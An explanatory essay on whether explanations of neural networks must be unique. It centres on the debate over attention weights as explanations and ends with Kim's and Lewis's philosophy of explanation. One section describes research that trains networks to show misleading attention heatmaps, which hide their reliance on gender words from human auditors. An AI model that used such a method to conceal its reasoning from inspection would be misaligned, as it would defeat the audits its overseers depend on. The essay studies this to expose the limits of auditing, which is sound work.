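# Must an explanation of a neural network be unique, and can a component that does not help accuracy explain anything?

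## What it means to explain a model's prediction

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters. Training sets them through many small corrections on example data. Engineers design the training procedure and the network's layout, but nobody writes the rule that the trained network uses to turn an input into an output, and reading the parameters one by one does not reveal it. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover such rules. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on internal mechanisms, describes the field's aim as understanding what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, beyond recording what it outputs.

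In this field, explaining a prediction means claiming that some feature of the input, some internal part of the network or some procedure led to the output. Such claims can be wrong. Since 2019, researchers have argued over whether to reject an explanation because a different one fits the same prediction just as well, or because the network's accuracy does not depend on the part identified in the explanation.

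### Explanations of a bad review

Jain and Wallace (2019) reproduce a film review in *Attention is not Explanation*. After fifteen minutes, the reviewer wonders whether to leave, sleep or keep watching, then sits through the film and concludes "what a waste of time". The network they trained to classify texts by sentiment gave the review a score of 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

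The most familiar kind of explanation is a picture of the review with some words highlighted. The network computes a weight for every word as it scores the review, and the shading shows these weights. Here "waste" stands out, so a reader might conclude that the network called the review negative because of that word.

An explanation can also refer to something inside the network. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on about 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text, roughly the next character, and gave it no sentiment labels. The network keeps 4,096 internal numbers, or units, while reading a text, and one of them separated favourable from unfavourable reviews. A cut-off on that unit correctly classified 92.30% of test reviews from IMDb, a standard collection of 50,000 film reviews,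 compared with 92.88% for a classifier with access to all 4,096 units. When the researchers held the unit at one extreme, the network generated positive reviews. At the other extreme it generated negative reviews, though with some positive sentences. On this account, a review is classified as negative because the sentiment unit ended up on the negative side. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have a counterpart. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* traces sentiment to a single direction, a fixed weighted combination of many units, and supports the claim with interventions on that direction.

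Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, explained networks' predictions by describing a simple procedure. They trained four types of network on three collections of reviews and searched for internal states that do not change when the network receives no input. These states lay close to a line. A word like "amazing" pushed the state towards one end, "horrible" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. In a network for Yelp reviews, which average about 175 words, the slowest-fading part of the state persisted for around 1,000 steps, so the opening words of a review still counted at the end. On this account, the networks keep a running tally of good and bad words, and the final position on the line determines the prediction. *Interpretability of the Intent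 Detection Problem* (2026) restates the result and generalizes it to networks that sort texts into N categories, which accumulate evidence in a space of N−1 dimensions.

A tally ignores word order, so it cannot handle "not bad", and Maheswaranathan and colleagues concede that they have probably not understood everything their networks do. The evidence from accuracy is mixed. On Yelp, the best network reached 95.84%, against 93.37% for a plain statistical model that ignores word order, which suggests that the network does more than count. On IMDb, however, the plain model reached 88.53% and beat all four networks.

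These explanations come from different networks and differ in scope. Highlighted words are a local explanation, the term *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) uses for an explanation of a particular decision. The sentiment unit and the tally are closer to global explanations, which concern the behaviour of the model as a whole.

### How attention enters the prediction

Software first cuts the review into tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. In Jain and Wallace's network a token is a word; in the network of Radford and colleagues it is a byte. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A recurrent network goes through the embeddings in order and updates an internal vector, the hidden state, at every step:

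h_(t+1) = F(h_t, x_t)

Here x_t is the current input, h_t is the current hidden state, and F is the learned update function. Jain and Wallace mainly used a bidirectional network, which processes the text both forwards and backwards, so the hidden state at each position contains information about the word there and the words around it.

Attention sets how much each position contributes to the result. A small scoring function gives every hidden state a number, and an operation with the name softmax turns these numbers into weights: it takes the exponential of each and divides by the total, so that all weights are positive and sum to one. If α_t is the attention weight of token t in a text of T tokens, the prediction is

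ŷ = σ(θ · h_α), where h_α = α_1 h_1 + α_2 h_2 + … + α_T h_T

The vector h_α is the attention-weighted sum of the hidden states. When there are two categories, multiplying h_α by the parameter vector θ gives a single number, which σ maps to a value between 0 and 1.

The order of the two operations makes no difference, so we can first multiply each hidden state by θ, which gives one number per token, and then take the weighted average of those numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that θ · h_t is −5.0 at "waste", −3.0 at "time" and −4.6 at "was". A weight of 0.8 on "waste" and 0.2 on "time" gives an average of −4.6, which σ turns into 0.01. Putting nearly all the weight on "was" also gives −4.6, and so the same 0.01. A neutral word like "was" can have such a negative value because its hidden state also contains information from the neighbouring words. For the same reason, a large weight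 on "waste" is a weight on the hidden state at that position, and we would need a further argument to treat it as a weight on the word itself.

Transformers are more complicated because every layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes its own weights for each position in the text. A model with twelve layers of twelve heads produces 144 sets of weights for every position. Blocks of ordinary neurons, known as MLP blocks, sit between the heads. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that heads and MLP blocks communicate through the residual stream, a running vector that each component reads from and adds its output to. From the second layer on, the heads mix vectors that earlier heads have already mixed, and no single list of weights leads directly to the output the way α does in the formula above. Bibal and colleagues noted in 2022 that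 few studies in the attention debate had dealt with multiple heads, so results from the simple recurrent classifier need separate confirmation in transformers.

### Faithful and plausible explanations, and the tests

A faithful explanation correctly describes how the model reached its output. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two. Highlighting "waste" is plausible to anyone who reads English, but it would be unfaithful if the network had in fact learned to reject every review that mentions "15 minutes". *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can also be plausible when the prediction is wrong.

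Jacovi and Goldberg's most serious example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because its explanations look better when the prediction is correct, yet every explanation is false. So neither human approval nor human performance can establish that an explanation is faithful. It is less clear what can, since the field has no agreed formal definition of a model's "reasoning process". Jacovi and Goldberg consider strict faithfulness practically unattainable, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information,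 and they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

In practice, researchers use importance measures, which are scores for how much an input or internal part matters. To find the leave-one-out importance of the word "waste" in the review, they delete it, run the network again, and measure the change in the output. Another importance measure is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes under a very small change to the input.

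Ablation removes a component's contribution in a trained model. For example, one could hold the sentiment unit at zero for every review and count how many verdicts change. Zero is only one possible replacement value. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation (2026)* distinguishes averages over chosen examples, values from a contrasting example, and constants learned by optimisation. Makou and colleagues report that the choice can change which components appear important.

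Patching replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another input. For example, a researcher could run the network on "what a waste of time" and on "what a treat", copy the sentiment unit's value from the second run into the first, and check whether the prediction turns positive. Researchers usually call the input that produces the behaviour of interest "clean" and the other "corrupt". Putting a corrupt value into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, and the reverse patch tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

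A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. One example is the set of attention heads and connections with which a language model continues a repeated sequence, producing D after A B C D … A B C. The usual test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Definitions vary in strength. *CircuitKIT (2026)*, which presents a software toolkit, defines a circuit as the small mechanism that the model actually uses. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability (2026)*, a circuit consists of components "hypothesized to drive the model's behavior on a task". Makou and colleagues require only a sparse part of the network that recovers much of the full model's performance. Their definition allows one behaviour to have several circuits, but under CircuitKIT's, two quite different candidates that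 pass the same test are a problem, because at least one of them seems to be misdescribed.

### The two questions

Some people require explanations to be exclusive, meaning that an explanation of a prediction fails if a substantially different one fits the same prediction equally well. For example, in the film review, Jain and Wallace found a second set of weights that highlights "was" instead of "waste" and leaves the score at 0.01.

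Whether an explanation is unique is a separate question from whether it is true. A procedure that always highlights the first word of a review gives exactly one explanation per prediction, but that explanation will rarely be faithful. Two different explanations can also be true of one network. For example, "the network keeps a tally" and "the sentiment unit was on the negative side" could both be true, because that unit could be where the network stores the tally. But if two explanations contradict each other and both fit the results of every available test, the tests have not established either one, though one may still be correct.

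A part of the network may help explain an output even if accuracy does not depend on it. Accuracy compares outputs with correct labels over a whole test set, whereas an explanation concerns how a particular trained network arrived at an output, right or wrong. The sentiment unit illustrates the difference. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained new classifiers on the units of Radford and colleagues' network. When they left out the sentiment unit, accuracy fell from 92.28% to 91.77% on IMDb and rose from 91.76% to 91.87% on a collection of single sentences from film reviews. On those sentences, a classifier with 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than one with the sentiment unit alone.

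The task therefore hardly needs the unit. A classifier that has the unit may still use it, because the retrained classifier is a different one that learned to draw on other units. The experiment also left the unit in place inside the language model, where it could still influence the rest of the model. To find out whether a given model relies on a component, one has to change the component in that model and observe the output. Radford and colleagues did this with generated text, and the effect was plain. Being able to read the sentiment off the unit does not show that the model relies on it, because a network may contain information that it never uses.

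Both questions became prominent in 2019, when Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights cannot explain a prediction if very different weights would have produced it too. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the weights provide "an explanation; not the explanation". But for tasks where weighting every token equally works just as well, they held that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

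## The argument that a faithful explanation must be the only one

Jain and Wallace had two objections to attention as explanation. They found that attention weights correlate only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores, and they argued from the existence of alternative weights. The dispute that followed was mostly about the argument from alternatives, which runs as follows:

1. If attention weights explain an output, then very different weights on the same input should change that output.
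2. Very different weights often leave the output almost unchanged.
3. So attention weights often do not explain the output.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion applies only where premise 2 holds, so it does not cover cases where different weights change the output. Jain and Wallace observe this limit in their text. They conclude that attention weights "largely do not" provide meaningful explanations, and they restrict the claim to recurrent networks, though their title omits both qualifications.

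Premise 1 needs the most support, and Jain and Wallace support it with the film review. One heatmap highlights "waste" and the other highlights "was", but the score is the same, so they consider the heatmaps equally plausible explanations. They hold that the two words cannot both be responsible for the score, and conclude that highlighting "waste" is misleading. This argument applies the requirement of exclusivity to a single prediction.

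The experiments on both sides are now dated. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that they mostly used encoder models for classification, which turn a whole text into a label, while current language models generate text token by token. Apart from some results on transformers, the figures below come from recurrent classifiers of 2019.

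### Why one output fits many sets of weights

Take a text of three tokens whose scores, θ · h_t, are 3, 1 and −1. The recurrent classifier's prediction depends only on the attention-weighted average of these scores, and two quite different sets of weights give the same average:

0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.5

0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1.5

The function σ turns 1.5 into about 0.82 in both cases, but a heatmap would highlight the first token in one case and the second in the other. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, but nonzero weights such as (0.3, 0.65, 0.05) also give an average of 1.5. Any weights of the form (a, 1.25 − 2a, a − 0.25) with a between 0.25 and 0.625 give the same average, and the first token has the largest weight only when a is above roughly 0.42.

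The same reasoning works for a text of any length. Write s_t for the score of token t and c for the average that produces the observed output. The T weights then have to satisfy two equations:

α_1 + α_2 + … + α_T = 1

α_1 s_1 + α_2 s_2 + … + α_T s_T = c

Each equation removes one dimension, so T − 2 remain. (If all the scores are equal, the second equation adds nothing to the first, and T − 1 remain.) An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, which leaves 177 dimensions. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue informally that it is no surprise Jain and Wallace found alternatives, since there are 179 numbers to combine into one.

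The weights must also be non-negative. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) show that this condition generally still allows alternative weights. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough step in any permitted direction keeps them above zero. The condition limits how far the weights can move, however, and in extreme cases no alternative remains. In the three-token example, only the weights (1, 0, 0) give an average of 3, because any weight on another token lowers the average.

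Brunner and colleagues worked this out for transformers, where an attention head mixes value vectors and outputs a vector. If that vector has d entries, the weights must satisfy d + 1 equations to keep the output the same, so for a text of T tokens at least T − d − 1 dimensions remain free. In BERT, a widely used transformer, d is 64, so a text of 179 tokens leaves at least 114 free dimensions. The simplest case is two tokens with the same value vector. As *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) notes, moving weight from one to the other does not change the output.

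One response is to agree on a standard choice among the alternatives. Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the head's output, and call the rest effective attention. This gives a single answer for each output, but some effective weights can be negative, so one can no longer read them as shares. In BERT, effective and ordinary attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the correlation between them fell as texts grew longer.

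### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

The algebra guarantees that alternatives exist. Jain and Wallace tested two things it does not guarantee: that the alternatives look very different from the original weights, and that typical changes to the weights make little difference to the output.

For the permutation test, they ran a trained network on a text and kept its hidden states. They then randomly shuffled the attention weights across positions 100 times, recomputing the prediction each time. They measured the change in the prediction as total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of output probabilities. With two categories, TVD is the size of the change in either category's probability. They reported the median change over the 100 shuffles for each text, which was 0.006 for the film review.

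In many texts, moving the attention weights to random words produced only a small median change in the prediction, even though a single token had held a large share of the attention. Someone looking at the heatmap of such a text would nevertheless conclude that a few words had determined the prediction.

The main exception was Diabetes, a set of hospital discharge summaries averaging 1,858 tokens. The network had to predict whether a summary carried the billing code for diabetes. For the positive class, shuffling changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few tokens are highly reliable signs of diabetes, so the prediction changes sharply when attention moves away from them.

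They also searched for the most different weights that would still fit. For each text, they looked for k sets of adversarial weights, α^(1) to α^(k), that solve this problem:

maximize Σ_i JSD(α^(i), α) + (1 / (k(k − 1))) Σ_(i<j) JSD(α^(i), α^(j))

subject to TVD(ŷ^(i), ŷ) ≤ ε for every i

The first sum increases with the adversarial sets' distance from the original weights α, and the second increases with their distance from each other. The condition keeps each new prediction ŷ^(i) within a tolerance ε of the original prediction ŷ. Jain and Wallace set ε to 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, because with many possible answers small shifts can add up to a large distance. In practice, they used a standard optimizer with a penalty for exceeding the tolerance.

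JSD stands for Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of weights p and q with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where KL(p ‖ m) = Σ_t p_t ln(p_t / m_t)

The divergence is zero when the two sets are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, when no token has weight in both sets. In the three-token example, it is only about 0.17, although the leading token changes.

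The search often came close to the maximum of 0.69. Distant alternatives were only slightly harder to find when the network put most of its attention on one token. Diabetes was again the exception, because the search mostly found weights near the original ones when the network predicted diabetes. It still found distant ones when the network predicted no diabetes.

The tolerance of 0.01 allows larger changes in the average score when a prediction is confident, because σ is nearly flat at both ends. At an output of 0.82, the average can move by about 0.07 in either direction. At an output of 0.998, it can fall from about 6.2 to 4.4. Part of what the search found therefore reflects this flatness. The alternatives are still real, but a large divergence on a very confident prediction is weaker evidence than the same divergence on a borderline one.

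The results also depended on the task and the network. Jain and Wallace report that attention weights behaved better in a simple network that averages word vectors instead of using a recurrent layer. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that shuffling the weights left most predictions correct in tasks with one text, such as sentiment analysis, but not in tasks with a pair of texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter likewise point out that Jain and Wallace's shuffles were much less successful on questions about CNN news articles.

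Some of the alternatives also differ less than their heatmaps suggest. In one of Jain and Wallace's question-answering tasks, the text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. According to Wiegreffe and Pinter, the adversarial weights in the question-answering examples move to another token of the same type as the correct word. Here either "garden" gives the right answer. Both maps highlight the same word, although the difference between them matters to someone who wants to know whether the network used the sentence about Sandra.

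### Whether a second explanation refutes the first

Wiegreffe and Pinter do not dispute that alternative explanations exist, but they reject premise 1. In their view, attention offers one explanation among possible others, and finding another does not make the first false or meaningless.

Whether this reply works depends on what the heatmap is meant to show. It could record the proportions in which the network mixed its hidden states. In the three-token example, suppose the network computed its output with the weights (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The weights (0.25, 0.75, 0) would have given the same output, but the network did not use them. There is only one correct record, and the software can print it, so we do not have to infer it from the output. On this reading premise 1 is false, and it does not matter that other weights would give the same output.

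Jain and Wallace are concerned with a stronger claim, that the network called the review negative *because* it attended to "waste". If this means that the verdict would have been different had the network attended to other words, then an alternative with the same verdict is evidence against the claim, but a single alternative found by deliberate search is not much evidence. A light can be on because someone flipped the switch, even if an electrician could have rewired the house to turn it on without the switch. The permutation test is better evidence for Jain and Wallace's conclusion because it concerns ordinary changes. If most ways of redistributing the attention don't change the verdict, then the network's actual distribution probably had little effect on it.

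Each side concedes something to the other. Jain and Wallace allow that their search may uncover other plausible explanations, in which case attention would provide sufficient but not exhaustive reasons. They consider this acceptable in some situations and problematic in others. They prefer a model that highlights all plausible explanations, but accept that others may find a sufficient explanation reasonable.

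Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether an explanation must be the only one, a requirement called exclusivity, depends on how explanation is defined. If an explanation only has to be a plausible rationale, they think the objection from alternatives is invalid and that researchers should ask people to judge the rationale, which Jain and Wallace did not do. Under a stricter definition, transparency, an explanation has to make the model as a whole understandable. They accept exclusivity for transparency because, if a model can produce many diverse sets of attention weights for the same prediction, analysing them does not reveal how it gets from inputs to outputs. The slides of their talk go further and list exclusivity under faithful explanation in general.

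So the two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both accept that alternatives matter when someone wants the one faithful account of a prediction, and both warn against treating attention as that account without further evidence. They disagree about whether Jain and Wallace found the right kind of alternatives.

Later writers have mostly kept a weaker version of the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes it to show that the model's output does not uniquely identify the attention weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that observing one attention pattern does not show that the pattern is necessary, and treats this as a reason to intervene on attention heads. Neither conclusion requires premise 1.

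### Weights that a trained model can produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection concerns premise 2. In an ordinary network, training adjusts the parameters that compute the attention weights together with those of all the other layers. Jain and Wallace instead computed new weights separately for each text and inserted them by hand. Nobody had shown that any trained model would produce such weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter refuse to count them as equally good explanations. Jain and Wallace concede that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the attention layer.

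The objection also has a mathematical form for transformers. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out that Brunner and colleagues considered how a head uses its weights but not how it computes them. A head compares a "query" vector for one token with a "key" vector for another, and the number of entries in these vectors limits which tables of weights it can produce. The head may therefore be unable to produce some of the alternatives that satisfy the equations. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than earlier work had implied, but can still fail to be unique when the text has more tokens than a value vector has entries. They also designed transformer variants with more identifiable weights, and report no loss of performance on ten text-classification datasets.

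To find out how much attention varies without an adversary, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with the same design and data but different random seeds, which determine the starting values of the parameters. They then compared these models' attention weights with the original model's. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, but on Diabetes, the weights for texts without the diagnosis already varied fairly arbitrarily from one seed to the next.

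Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the Diabetes result makes the distant attention weights Jain and Wallace found there less impressive. This is a fair criticism of the adversarial search, which had no baseline, but the result also supports Jain and Wallace. If ordinary retraining can produce quite different attention, then the alternatives come from real models and don't have to be inserted by hand. The talk acknowledges that when trained models give similar predictions with different attention, attention may be a bad explanation.

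Their main experiment was to train an adversary, a complete network that imitates the predictions of an ordinary base model while its attention moves as far away as possible. For each text, the adversary a and the base model b enter this loss, which training tries to make small:

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

The first term penalizes differences in prediction, and the second rewards differences in attention. A larger λ puts more emphasis on the second term. The adversary uses the same parameters for every text, so its attention weights cannot be tuned to each text separately.

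Wiegreffe and Pinter ran this on four datasets. They left out two collections of news texts, where a network with equal weights on all tokens did about as well as one with learned weights. For each dataset, the table below shows the most accurate adversary whose attention differed from the base model's by an average JSD of at least 0.4. F1 measures accuracy by combining the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. Anemia is a second set of discharge summaries, which the network has to classify as acute or chronic anemia.

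| Dataset | F1 of base model | F1 of adversary | Difference in predictions (TVD) | Difference in attention (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

These adversaries are as accurate as the base models, or nearly so. The full results in the appendix support Jain and Wallace even more strongly. On IMDb, another adversary reached a divergence of 0.615, not far from the maximum, with an F1 of 0.905 and an average difference in predictions of 0.022. A network trained to imitate the base model, without also being trained to change its attention, still differed from it by 0.011. On SST, one adversary raised the divergence from 0.075 to 0.624, while the difference in predictions rose from 0.032 to 0.036. On Anemia, an adversary with a divergence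 of 0.576 had an F1 of 0.938, the same as the base model.

On Diabetes, the attention weights were harder to change without lowering the F1 score. F1 fell to 0.759 at a divergence of 0.494. At 0.646 it was 0.690, lower than the 0.706 of a network with equal weights. Jain and Wallace had also found Diabetes to be an exception with both of their methods.

Wiegreffe and Pinter plot a curve for each dataset, with the difference in attention on the horizontal axis and the difference in predictions on the vertical axis. The longer the curve stays low, the easier it is to change attention without changing the predictions, and the weaker the support for using attention as a faithful explanation. Most of the curves stayed low at first, and Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that this lends support to Jain and Wallace. The curve for positive cases in Diabetes came closest to rising immediately.

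Wiegreffe and Pinter argue, however, that Jain and Wallace's earlier experiment greatly exaggerated the effect. For a given difference in attention, Jain and Wallace's hand-inserted weights changed the predictions much less than any trained network did. In the IMDb review phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's method moved all the attention to one arbitrary token, whereas the trained adversary still gave several tokens a weight above 0.1. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a summary for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) write that alternative weights can be found but are "not necessarily as prevalent as others have claimed", and that how well attention works as an explanation depends on the task.

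The results support a weaker form of premise 2, since for three of the four datasets there are networks with nearly the same predictions and very different attention. It is less clear what this means for the explanation of the base model, because the adversary is a different network. A fixed network produces exactly one set of attention weights for a given text, so finding alternatives that a model could really produce requires a second model.

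Jacovi and Goldberg identify two assumptions behind this change of subject. They think Jain and Wallace rely on the "prediction assumption", that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. They think Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the "model assumption", that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg don't defend either assumption, and both are doubtful. Two programs can sort every list correctly by different methods, and a correct description of one will be false of the other. Similarly, the base model and its adversary might process a review differently, and each attention map might be accurate for its own model. Wiegreffe and Pinter have some evidence that the two maps are not interchangeable, since the adversary's weights were usually poor guides for a simpler model.

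The trained adversary therefore shows that the data and the predictions do not determine the attention, but not that the base model's attention misdescribes that model. Jacovi and Goldberg, who expect no explanation to be strictly faithful, doubt that more counterexamples of either kind would help. They would rather ask for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side and noted that both positions rested mainly on experiments.

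### Models trained to show misleading attention

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, share Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that nobody would rely on hand-inserted weights as an explanation, because no model produces them. Their own experiments avoid this problem by training networks to keep their attention away from certain words, on tasks where those words were known to be necessary for high accuracy. If a network remains accurate while its heatmap leaves out those words, the heatmap is misleading whether or not there are other explanations.

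Their method adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

R = −λ ln(1 − A)

A is the total attention on the forbidden words. The penalty is zero when A is zero and grows without limit as A approaches one.

In the main task, the network reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the data are men, and Pruthi and colleagues removed nine tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians to make gender even more predictive. A recurrent network was 96.4% accurate, or 93.3% without access to words like "she" and "Mr". It normally placed 50.3% of its attention on these words. With the penalty, this share fell to 0.08%, and accuracy was still 96.4%.

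The method failed in one case. The task was to judge the sentiment of a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. When the recurrent network was trained not to attend to any of the review, its accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the network was too small to avoid the review and still classify it accurately. BERT did both. Its average attention to the review dropped from 59% to less than 0.01%, while its accuracy went from 90.8% to 90.9%. The result on misleading attention is therefore one of the few from 2019 that also covers a transformer.

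Three graduate students then looked at heatmaps for the surgeon task, 50 for each kind of attention, and said whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with manipulated attention. They still rated the manipulated heatmaps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Heatmaps made with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method scored only 1.00, because they tended to put all the attention on one uninformative word. Three participants is a very small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly.

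The study shows a serious problem for anyone who wants to audit a model through its attention, since a developer with something to hide could train the model in the same way. It is weaker evidence about models that nobody has manipulated. The ordinary network put half of its attention on the gender words, and it did use them, so an auditor would have drawn the right conclusion. Pruthi and colleagues leave open whether ordinary attention is informative, but they argue that people could rely on it only if they knew how the model was trained.

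They also investigated how the networks remained accurate. In a task where a network had to identify a person's gender from the pronouns in a biography, they set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero after training. The recurrent network did not need the small weights that had remained there. It still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because its hidden states had already carried the information to neighbouring words. A simpler network without recurrent connections fell to about 50%, because it had relied on tiny weights and made up for them by greatly enlarging the pronouns' vectors.

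Even networks with the same design did not always learn the same trick. In tasks such as reversing a sequence of words, Pruthi and colleagues trained pairs of manipulated networks that differed only in their random seed. In some cases the attention went to a position one or two away from the needed word, and in others it all went to the first hidden state.

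## When two explanations compete and when they are compatible

Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention is one explanation among possible others, which assumes that one prediction can have several correct explanations. Philosophers disagreed about this kind of assumption long before anyone tried to explain neural networks. Most of their examples are human actions and accidents, but the arguments also apply to attention weights.

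### Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion

When someone climbs a ladder, a physiologist can explain the climb by nerve signals and muscles, and a friend can explain it by what the climber wanted and believed. In 1968, Norman Malcolm argued that one action cannot have both explanations. In *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1989), Jaegwon Kim defended the general principle that "no event can be given more than one complete and independent explanation". Kim still concluded, and repeated in *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa* (1990), that the climb can have both explanations. The principle then requires at least one of them to be incomplete or to depend on the other.

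*Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* (Moore, 2016) collects Kim's reasons. One is that if the physiological event was enough to produce the climb, the climb would have happened with or without the belief and the desire, so they are irrelevant to it. This doesn't follow from sufficiency alone. In a row of ten dominoes, the fall of the first is enough to bring down the last, but the last would have stayed up if someone had removed the fifth. An event can be sufficient because it causes another event that is also needed. Kim's inference therefore works only if the belief and the desire are neither a step between the physiological event and the climb nor part of what the physiological event consists of.

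Another reason is what Kim calls explanatory realism, the view that a causal explanation is correct only if what it cites really was a cause. Kim also holds that an event has at most one sufficient cause at any given time, so the limit on causes also limits explanations. Fuhrmann and Mendonça, in *Causas excludentes*, defend this derivation against critics. The derivation's weak point is the limit on causes, which not all philosophers accept. Even if that limit holds, it applies only to causes at a single moment, so an explanation that cites the first domino and one that cites the fifth can both be correct.

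Kim also appeals to simplicity, saying that once we have a complete explanation, any further one is "excess baggage". That is sensible advice when we are deciding whether to assume a hidden second cause, but it doesn't apply when we already know that both causes were present.

### What would make an explanation complete

McIntyre (2002) notes in *Supervenience and Explanatory Exclusion* that Kim declines to give general definitions of "complete" and "independent" and relies on particular cases. Kim's explanatory exclusion principle looks quite different depending on how those terms are defined.

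David Lewis (1986), in *Causal Explanation*, offers the main alternative to Kim. For him, to explain an event is "to provide some information about its causal history". In his example, an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car together cause a crash. If any one of them had been missing, the crash would not have happened, or would have been much less likely. Each of these causes has earlier causes, and there are always further stages between any two that we mention. One person may call the tyre "the cause" of the crash, another the drunkenness, and a third the bad upbringing that made the driver reckless. According to Lewis, they disagree only about which part of the history is most important for some purpose, such as assigning blame.

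Lewis accepts that every event has one explanation that is complete in the fullest sense, the whole truth about its causal history. If "complete" means this, Kim's principle is true but has no practical effect, because nobody is ever likely to have such an explanation.

A weaker definition counts an explanation as complete if it lists causes that together guarantee the event. Such explanations exist, but a single event has many of them. The state of the row when the second domino falls guarantees that the last will fall, and so does its state when the fifth falls. Lewis adds that an explanation complete in this sense can still be poor, if it covers a lot that we took for granted and nothing that we wanted to know.

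Lewis therefore thinks that philosophers should stop looking for a standard unit of explanation. Carl Hempel, whose theory dominated the field for decades, compared an unfinished causal explanation to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere. Lewis replies that a shipwreck has scattered the treasure over the seabed. We will never find all of it, but every coin is worth having and may lead to others.

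Neural networks are unusual because we can get an explanation that is complete in the modest sense, since software can print every operation between the embeddings and the score. The printout would be useless to most people, and Lewis counts giving someone more information than they can handle as one way to explain badly. A heatmap of attention weights is incomplete even in the modest sense, because the weights determine the score only in combination with the hidden states and the parameters θ.

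Kim's principle therefore does not imply that two heatmaps compete. That conclusion would require the much stronger principle that no event has two correct *partial* explanations, and the crash is a counterexample to that principle.

A drawback of Lewis's view is that its standard for explanatory information is very low. A doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" gives some explanatory information, because the statement rules out the possibility that opium merchants secretly gave the patient a different drug. An accurate attention map also meets this standard, because it reports one step of the calculation. So Lewis can defend attention against the objection that it is not the only explanation, but not against the objection that it tells us very little.

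### What would make two explanations independent

Kim does not count two explanations as independent if one reduces to the other. If the climber's reasons reduce to physiology, he writes, "then in truth there is only one explanation here". Moore's example is the ability to recognise that one object is a rotated image of another. A psychologist says the mind rotates a mental image, and a neuroscientist describes the brain activity that carries out the rotation. Under the 1989 principle, both explanations can stand because the first depends on the second.

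Kim once allowed a mental event to count as a cause by way of the physical event it depends on, but by 2005 he regarded this as an "empty verbal ploy". Moore proposes the same change for explanations, so that a complete explanation excludes all others, including those that depend on it. A full neural account of sleep would then make mentioning tiredness unnecessary. Moore argues that this stricter rule allows mental explanations only if mental events are something more than physical events.

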